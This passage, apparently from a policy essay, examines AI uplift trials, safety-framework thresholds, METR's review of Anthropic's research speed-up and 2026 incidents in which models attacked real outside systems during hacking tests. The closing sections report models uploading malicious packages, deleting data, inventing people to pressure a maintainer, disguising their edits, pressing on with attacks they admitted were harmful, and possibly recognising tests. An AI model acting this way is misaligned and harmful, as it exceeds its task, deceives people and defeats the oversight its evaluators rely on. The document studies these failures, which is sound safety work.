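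Participants gained nothing on one benchmark, where the group with models scored 53% and the group without scored 58%. Everyone had received the key research paper for that task, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that it tested how well people could read the paper rather than whether they could find it. If they are right, part of the uplift on other tasks may have come from faster searching. The models had their ordinary safeguards on, but 90% of the people who used them gave no sign of having trouble with those safeguards.

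### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran the most careful of the three studies. They recruited people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All received four hours of training in using AI. They then assigned 77 people to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters.

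Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. The only training they received was in safety. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with models and five people without them completed the core tasks, so on the outcome that the researchers had registered in advance there was no sign of uplift. Most of the other measures leaned the other way:

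- In the task of growing cells, 69% of the group with models succeeded and 55% of the other group did, a gap that just missed statistical significance.
- The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- When the researchers pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

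The pooled estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers turned to it after seeing how few people had finished. Still, the results as a whole don't seem to be evidence that the models were useless.

The records also give some idea of what went wrong. Models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that beginners would struggle to notice. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work, and heavy users did no better than light users at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think less of the models' help, while people without them became more convinced that they would have been useful.

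Models of the same generation produced a large uplift on computer tasks but no clear uplift in a laboratory. One likely reason is that the model could often supply the finished answer to a computer task, whereas laboratory work also requires manual skill. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone frequently scored higher than the novices they were helping, so some participants would have done better to copy the model's answer. But the two studies also differed in their participants, scoring and time limits, and the core laboratory tasks were so difficult that a real benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

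### How many people a trial needs

Take the earlier example, in which a model raises the success rate from 5% to 15%. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that rise (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. They need roughly this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. A slightly more exact formula gives 141, so the trial needs about 140 people per group, or 280 in all.

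With 10 people per group, the chance of detecting the same threefold rise is under 1%, and there is a 20% chance that nobody in the group with the model succeeds (0.85^10). The developer could then truthfully report that no participant completed the task with the model's help, even though the model had tripled their chances of success.

The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size with two equal groups would detect the rise only about 42% of the time.

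Grading work on a scale, as Anthropic's trial did, helps small trials because a score carries more information than a pass or a fail. Even so, a trial with nine people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large. Anthropic's trial could have detected a dramatic improvement in people's plans, but it might well have missed a moderate one.

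Hong and colleagues did this power calculation properly but overestimated how many people would succeed. They expected 19% to succeed without models and 40% with them, in which case 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. Outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were also far too high for beginners. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

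The main result is therefore compatible with models making success 2.6 times as likely or cutting the chance of success by three-quarters. It is decent evidence against a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a doubling.

### Where the comparison with drug trials breaks down

More participants would not solve every problem. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in the summer of 2025, and sorted what they heard into nine challenges. Some are familiar from other fields, such as finding suitable participants. Others arise because AI breaks assumptions that a drug trial can usually make:

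| What a drug trial can usually assume | What happens with AI | What the interviewees suggested |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment stays the same | Developers update models and filters, sometimes without notice | Guaranteed access to one labelled version |
| The control group can't easily get the treatment | AI is part of search engines and everyday software | Restricted laptops, and an amnesty for people who admit cheating |
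| Taking the treatment requires no skill | Results depend on how well people question the model and check its answers | Training for everyone, or separate results by skill |
| Patients don't know which group they are in | A chatbot has no convincing placebo | Graders who don't know who had the model |

Paskov and colleagues consider only the first of these problems specific to language models. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study said that after an update, the model refused more requests than before and the team could no longer access the earlier version. Hong and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when new models came out twice during August and they gave participants access to them. Everyone in the group with models got the new ones at the same time, so the comparison between the groups stayed fair. But the result applies to a changing mixture of models that nobody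 else can now reproduce.

When a company is deciding whether to release a model, a trial with an internet-only control group may overstate what the model adds, because attackers may already be able to use last year's models, some of which anyone can download. But if developers always compare a new model with its predecessor, they can miss a steady build-up, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. Five releases that each make success 1.3 times as likely would together make it about 3.7 times as likely (1.3^5), even though none of the five trials would look alarming.

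User skill changes over time too. An interviewee at an AI company thought that a complete beginner would show little uplift at first, but might succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Another complained that people confuse how much a model helps people today with how much it will help in a few years, once they have got much better at using it. The decision to release a model depends heavily on how much it will help later, but a trial before release measures only how much it helps now.

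### NIST's draft guidance

NIST opened a draft on these trials, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (Special Publication (SP) 2400-801), for comment on 24 November 2026. It comes from CAISSI, which also wrote the draft guide to benchmarks. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term federal agencies now use in place of "artificial intelligence" under Executive Order 14434, according to the FDA's *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors* (2026), a page of the US drug regulator's guidance on cancer trials.

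The document is an initial public draft, open for comment for 90 days, until 22 February 2027. That is more than twice as long as NIST allowed for the latest revision of its vocabulary of attacks, and the extra time seems sensible for a less settled subject. The final version may come much later. NIST's benchmark guide was apparently still a draft eight months after its comment period closed, and at that pace the uplift guidance would remain a draft until at least late October 2027.

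There is a case for writing official guidance now, even though the people who run these trials still have doubts about them. The doubts are mostly about how far the results generalize, and the interviewees didn't think anyone should stop running trials. Several of their proposals also need someone to coordinate them. A single research team can't make a developer keep an old model available, and it gains little from building a library of tasks for its competitors. A government body is in a better position to get agreement on shared tasks and standard control groups, and a draft that invites objections is an easy way to start.

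People might treat compliance with official guidance as proof that a trial's findings are sound. A developer could follow good guidance on randomisation and grading, run a trial with 10 people per group, and truthfully announce that it had found no significant uplift. That result would be nearly worthless because such a small trial could easily miss a real uplift, but citing the guidance's official reference number would make it sound much more credible. The guidance could prevent this fairly easily by asking developers to report the smallest uplift that each trial had a good chance of detecting.

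### From volunteers to attackers

Medical researchers have already worked out most of the procedure for these trials. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the participants started. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using NIST's public source of random numbers. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled them before grading, and the researchers wrote their analysis code before learning who was in which group. They reported the trial according to CONSORT, the checklist that medical journals use.

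These steps leave records, so an auditor could check them and a rule could require them now. The records also show where a team departed from its plan. For example, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after the laboratory work had ended, but before they knew who was in which group. They disclosed the change, so readers can judge whether it matters.

Better procedures can't make the volunteers representative of real attackers. Unlike drug trials, which recruit patients who resemble those who will later take the drug, uplift trials recruit students to stand in for terrorists. A real attacker might be more determined than a student paid by the hour, work with others and have years instead of weeks. An attacker might also lack an equipped laboratory, and the trial left out the work of setting one up and acquiring materials. These differences bias the results in opposite directions,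 and nobody knows which bias is larger.

Trials also measure average effects along one route to harm. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that finding no uplift on the route a study tested doesn't rule out uplift on others. An average over 77 people may also hide the result of one capable person, which matters because a single capable attacker could do enormous harm. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

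By July 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5 as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, though not new ones. A trial measuring help with new weapons would need experts, who are much harder to recruit than undergraduates, and researchers could not let them actually make such weapons. A "creative biology" uplift trial that Anthropic reported in February 2026 comes closer to measuring that kind of help.

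For these reasons, uplift would make a poor legal limit. A law could require developers to run trials, follow the medical procedures and publish the results with their uncertainty, but a cap on uplift at a factor of two would be hard to apply even if uplift were measured only in volunteers. With the success rate in Hong and colleagues' control group, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to detect a doubling. An eight-week trial would also take up most of the ten weeks between Anthropic's last two releases.

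## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

A rough estimate of uplift is a poor basis for a legal cap, but it may be good enough for a company to decide when to be more careful. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy in which they promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has certain capabilities. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began to publish frameworks that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more have since done the same.

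### If a model can do X, then Y

A developer starts with a threat model, which describes a plausible way its AI could lead to a catastrophe. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI development. The developer then sets a threshold for the relevant capability and chooses tests to find out whether a model has reached it. If one has, the response might be tighter security for the model's weights, stronger filters, or a halt until these protections are in place.

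Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a public benchmark of biology questions, tasks in which the model tried to automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and an uplift trial with novices, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Benchmarks work best for ruling out danger, since a model that can't answer basic questions won't be much help. Once models pass them, as they mostly do in biology, developers have to rely on other kinds of test.

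A complete rule might look like this invented one:

> If the model beats the median virologist on our 200 unpublished laboratory questions, we will not release it until two outside teams have each spent 150 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) call the measure that triggers the rule a key risk indicator and the measure of the safeguards a key control indicator. They would also want the company to explain why 150 hours is enough to keep the remaining risk below a limit it stated in advance. Most published thresholds are much vaguer than this.

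### One threshold in three wordings

METR's survey includes the wording of the biological threshold at three companies as of December 2025:

| | Anthropic (CBRN-3) | OpenAI (High) | Google DeepMind (CBRN uplift level 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
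| What it helps them do | Make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Cause more expected harm in set scenarios |
| How much it helps | "Significantly" | "Meaningful" help | Enough to add harm "at severe scale" |
| Compared with what | Not stated in the definition | The tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |

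A company would need different evidence for each of these thresholds, though they sound similar. If a trial found that a model raised novices' chance of making a pathogen from 5% to 15%, someone applying Anthropic's wording would have to decide whether 10 percentage points is significant, and whether people who can make the pathogen could also deploy it. Under OpenAI's wording, the control group should have only the tools of 2021. If the group could use today's internet, where search engines give AI-written answers, the trial could understate how much the model helps compared with those tools.

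Applying Google DeepMind's wording also requires an estimate of how often people attempt attacks. If one group attempted an attack every five years, a success killed 10,000 people, and the model raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the model would add an average of 200 deaths a year (0.2 × 0.10 × 10,000). Only the 0.10 comes from a test of the model.

The fixed baselines at OpenAI and Google DeepMind at least avoid the "boiling frog" problem, in which small capability gains add up without any one of them crossing a threshold. Anthropic has since switched to the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, so at least one of the three developers' threshold wordings was out of date within a year.

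### How the frameworks score

METR found published frameworks from twelve companies and checked them for nine common elements. All twelve companies described safeguards for release, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Only nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven said they would try to draw out a model's full ability in tests. Six companies included all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

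METR mostly recorded whether companies' frameworks contained particular elements. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 grades. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

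| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, meaning safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis of risks, including thresholds | 17% | 39% |

The absolute scores are debatable. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. They also assumed that AI companies should offer the same level of assurance as much older industries, and they took their criteria from a framework that one of them, Campos, had helped write.

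A company that wants better governance can copy a competitor or a bank by appointing a risk officer and an internal auditor. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described something like an executive risk officer in detail. Companies have much less to copy when they set thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often depended on undefined words like "severe". Most scored near zero on looking for risks outside the standard list. On loss of control over a model, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had.

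General risk-management standards don't fill this gap. Under ISO 31000, the best-known one, an organisation decides what kinds and amounts of risk it will take, then identifies, analyses and treats its risks accordingly. Because the standard applies to any organisation, it doesn't specify, for example, how much biological skill makes a model dangerous. Developers' frameworks do name dangerous abilities, but they rarely state how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared the two kinds of document and see them as complementary.

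### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because each model could help build the next one sooner, leaving less time to test it and add safeguards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. A doubling looks much easier to measure than "significantly help", and the events of 2026 are a good test of whether it is.

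In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of model use that had too few participants and overly coarse answer options, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic might overlook a large speed-up in research that came before full automation. METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence suggested that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't automate research.

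By August the answer was much less clear-cut. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

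METR then spent eleven weeks on its own assessment, from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Several other figures were also in circulation:

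| What someone measured | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised the team |
| Growth in Anthropic's scores on a composite of many benchmarks | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4× |
| Code merged per day in spring 2026, against 2021–2024 | 8× |
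| Staff's impression of their own productivity, from Slack polls | 12× |

The last two rows measure something else. Someone who writes code eight times as fast may still wait days for a training run, and many of the extra experiments will lead nowhere. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to argue that researchers who produce eight times as much code get at least twice as much done, assuming the code is as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

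The first three rows concern the right quantity, but two falls well inside all of their ranges. Whether a company has crossed the threshold also depends on what the threshold counts. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, with other causes such as hiring making up the rest. On that guess, if the rate of progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 1). A company could truthfully report that it had crossed the threshold if it counted the whole speed-up, or that it hadn't if it counted only AI's share.

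METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

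Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading. Still, anyone who read only the system card would have got the wrong idea. Acting on expectations is sensible for a threshold meant to give early warning, because the next model may already exist by the time the doubling is beyond dispute. But relying on expectations also makes the decision much harder to check.

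### What an outsider could have verified

Someone with only public information could have got part of the way. Benchmark scores and release dates are public, so anyone can fit a trend to them. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as one jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

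METR could see scores for those models and the dates on which most staff got access to them, so it could check Anthropic's arithmetic and compare the public report with the private one. These checks found problems with the miscounted answer in the February report and the "not yet" in the August one. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records for the scores.

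The rest of the public can check much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, and on this subject it is partly a safety reason. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

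No checker could verify two parts of the judgement. METR's 80% was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. The company's expectations about future models can't be verified until those models exist. An auditor could, however, confirm that Anthropic wrote down a forecast with a date, a number and the approver's name, and could compare it with the outcome a year later.

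### A test suite that lasts seven months

A threshold also needs a test that still distinguishes between models when the rule takes effect. METR's time horizon, probably the best-known measure of AI agents' capabilities, shows how hard that is.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task, then fits a curve of success against task length. If, for example, the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, a model with a 27-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a task of just under seven hours and a 20% chance of completing one of 108 hours.

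Public models had reached up to 27 hours by November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose that the hardest tasks in a test suite take a person 108 hours. The horizon needs two doublings to get there, so the suite would last about seven months. For comparison:

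| Period | Doublings | Horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks, the gap between Anthropic's last two releases in the Fable line | 0.6 | 42 hours |
| 7.2 months | 2 | 108 hours |
| 38 weeks, the waiting time for ISO/IEC ballots and comments | 2.4 | About 145 hours |
| 36 months, the normal limit for an International Standard | 10 | About 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work |

Nobody knows whether the trend will continue for ten more doublings, so the last row is not a forecast. But the problem would remain even if progress slowed to half its present speed, because the horizon would still reach 864 hours in 36 months, eight times the length of the hardest task.

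This has already happened on a smaller scale. On 29 January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On 8 May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added longer tasks, but these require a lot of human work. Before anyone tests a model, having two people attempt each of fifty 100-hour tasks takes 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

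Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were nearly equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold defined as "ten times the current horizon" would require a larger improvement in capability from some starting points than from others.

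A long time horizon on tidy tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on messy ones. METR's November update included work that calls for judgement, and models did worse at it. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones. Messy tasks are the ones that matter for a threshold on AI research, which is partly why METR examined Anthropic's records instead of relying on its own test suite.

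A standard could still set out how to build such a suite, how to measure the time people take on its tasks, and when to retire the suite, for example once a model passes half of the hardest tasks. The tasks would have to be in a separate document that someone can update every few months.

### Who checks, and on whose terms

If the company sets the threshold, chooses the test and interprets the result, the outside evaluator's independence matters a great deal. METR is more independent than a paid consultant because it took no payment from Anthropic for the research assessment and kept control of its methods and conclusions. METR also announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could survive losing one company's goodwill.

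METR still depends on the companies for access. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it supplied free tokens that METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the other companies that have provided access and tokens. A company might not invite back an evaluator who is too harsh, and no law obliges it to find another. METR also has an intellectual stake in safety frameworks because it first proposed them. These ties don't appear to have made METR timid, since it publicly contradicted Anthropic twice in one year, but rule-makers can't assume that every evaluator will be as willing to contradict a developer.

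The evidence that outside reviews change what companies do is thinner. Anthropic planned to revise its February report after METR's criticism. METR had also urged it to look for a speed-up short of full automation, and by August the company was reporting on such a speed-up. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold five days after METR published its assessment, although it had already told investors that it might do so imminently. These are changes to documents and declarations. Anthropic released its next models four days after METR's assessment. METR's list of its own work mentions newly discovered vulnerabilities and a follow-up by OpenAI to its recommendations, but no delayed or cancelled release. That absence proves little, because a company might well keep such a decision private.

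### Whether a rough threshold is worth having

The best defence of thresholds is that they don't need to be precise, because ability is growing so quickly that even a large measurement error shifts the date when a model appears to cross one by a fairly short time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that a systematic error in the human completion times could move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is 1.2 doublings, so a company that had promised stronger security at a 50-hour horizon would act a little over four months too early or too late.

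A developer that recognizes a crossed threshold four months late could put out one or two releases without the safeguards, while applying them four months early is an inconvenience. It is therefore sensible to set the threshold low and treat doubtful cases as crossed, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

This defence covers errors in measurement, but not a test that measures the wrong thing. If Naam's 33-fold gap is right, it equals about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the current rate. Models could then cross an AI research threshold based only on benchmarks very early, and companies might learn to ignore it.

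Even an inaccurate threshold is useful once a company has published it, because other people can notice when it changes. Stelling and colleagues found that commitments in several frameworks had become weaker without a change log or a clear justification. They also found companies that measure risk relative to their competitors, so that each could relax its standards because the others had. Both would have been much harder to notice if the companies had published nothing. Similarly, in August, METR could object to Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" because there was a number to compare with 1.97, an objection it could not have made to "not yet dramatically".

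A rule could therefore leave the level to the company and still require a good deal:

- the result that would trigger the threshold, stated before testing
- the estimate and its range, in place of a bare "not reached"
- a dated log of changes to the framework, with reasons
- an outside reviewer who may disclose what the company redacted and whether it mattered

All of these can be checked, and the second would have prevented the dispute over the August report. But current incentives favor vagueness. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Unless the state requires a minimum of detail, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to write that it "may consider" a pause "as appropriate", which promises almost nothing, rather than promise to stop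 at a stated score and risk breaking that promise.

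## Tests of how models behave, and the 2026 incidents during testing

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. Developers separately try to assess whether a capable model would do something harmful that nobody asked for, using propensity evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave. In the summer of 2026, several companies and AISI disclosed that models had attacked real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The investigations that followed are some of the best evidence so far on how much we can learn from propensity evaluations.

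### Why tendencies are harder to test than abilities

To show that a model can break into a network, a tester needs it to succeed only once. The tester can try a hundred prompts and keep the best one, because the aim is to find the limit of the model's ability. This method doesn't work for measuring a model's tendency to misbehave, because the prompt partly determines the behaviour. A tester who searches long enough will probably find a situation in which the model misbehaves, but that won't show how often it would do so in ordinary use. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* described tests of this tendency as "still nascent" and pointed out that they have to establish whether a model will actually misbehave when it gets the opportunity.

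Models may also act differently in a test, which can bias the result in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it takes the situation for a test of its conduct, so the test will understate the problem. It may also attack systems more readily if it takes them for simulations, in which case the test will overstate the problem.

Hiding a test from a model is difficult. AISI reported in April 2026 that, although it had taken some countermeasures, an agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running tests) had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

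### What a clean record shows

The behaviour that matters most may also be rare. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, a tester can say that the rate is probably below 1%. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks, it could still misbehave in up to 10,000 of them. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take three million clean runs, and a single hacking exercise can take a model ten hours or more.

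The bound is often weaker than this. Testers commonly write 100 scenarios and run each one three times. If the model tends to do the same thing in every run of a scenario, the 300 runs give little more information than 100 would, and the bound is closer to 3%.

The test is even weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose the model recognises the test in 90% of the 300 runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 30 runs show how it behaves when it takes the situation for real, so its rate of misbehaviour in such situations could be as high as 10%. In practice, the tester doesn't know how many runs to discount, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

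Even a tight bound applies only to situations like those in the test, and the 2026 incidents happened in a situation nobody had thought to include.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and had found three incidents in which a model broke into outside organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August, which dated from January. All four took place in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic describes the incidents as follows:

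- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them probably security companies' scanners, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into that company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
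- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations, and stopped when it worked out that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Meta and Google made similar disclosures in August and September. Google's model had gained access to three outside systems.

AISI's incident was different because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, as it normally did in hacking tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's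 security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models never did, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 28% (using the exact formula, which is better than 3/n for so few runs), so they are very weak evidence that a model's rate is low.

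The figure of 9 out of 43 is also hard to interpret, because every formula above assumes independent runs and these were not. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

AISI lists several causes besides the open internet connection. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear to have no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents to stay off outside systems or to avoid deceiving people. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

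The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A safety test that sampled 500 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the six. But when Anthropic simulated the essentials of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Both figures are about right for the runs they describe, so a model's rate of misbehaviour means little unless the situation is specified.

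### AISI's replays

After the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested what would have stopped the model. When the record of a long task gets too long for a model to handle, software replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the model continues from there. The AISI researchers started their replays with the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Another model simulated everything that happened next, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of added information.

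The added information changed Mythos 5's answers to direct questions but not its attacks. After about four additions, the model usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every replay, which puts the true rate of continuing above about 89%.

Adding a section to the summary that said not to attack did make a difference. The model then continued in 3 of 25 replays, though with so few replays the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. This is a large improvement, but a poor result for an explicit prohibition. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an instruction would normally be in the prompt, where a model might be more likely to follow it.

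Five other models also often continued the attack when, if asked, they acknowledged that it would hurt someone. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never did this. The finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all of them Claude, still showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

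The replays all started in the middle of an attack, so the researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios. In each one, the model had a hacking exercise with a defined target and a record of failed attempts. They counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it didn't |
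|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
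| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom of the table mean different things. GPT-5.5 has the longer clean record, but its reasoning suggests that it mostly gave up because the attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead, and OpenAI's two later models did so more often.

The table suggests that the Claude models improved a great deal after Mythos 5, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, though when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of its behaviour 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the later Claude models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

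GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and the other models in less than 10%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which reported the pre-release tests, treated the attacks as unsanctioned because they were outside the task whether or not the target existed. OpenAI could argue, however, that the 32% shows only how its model behaves in a simulation it has identified as one.

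That seems right to me as a rule for evaluators,

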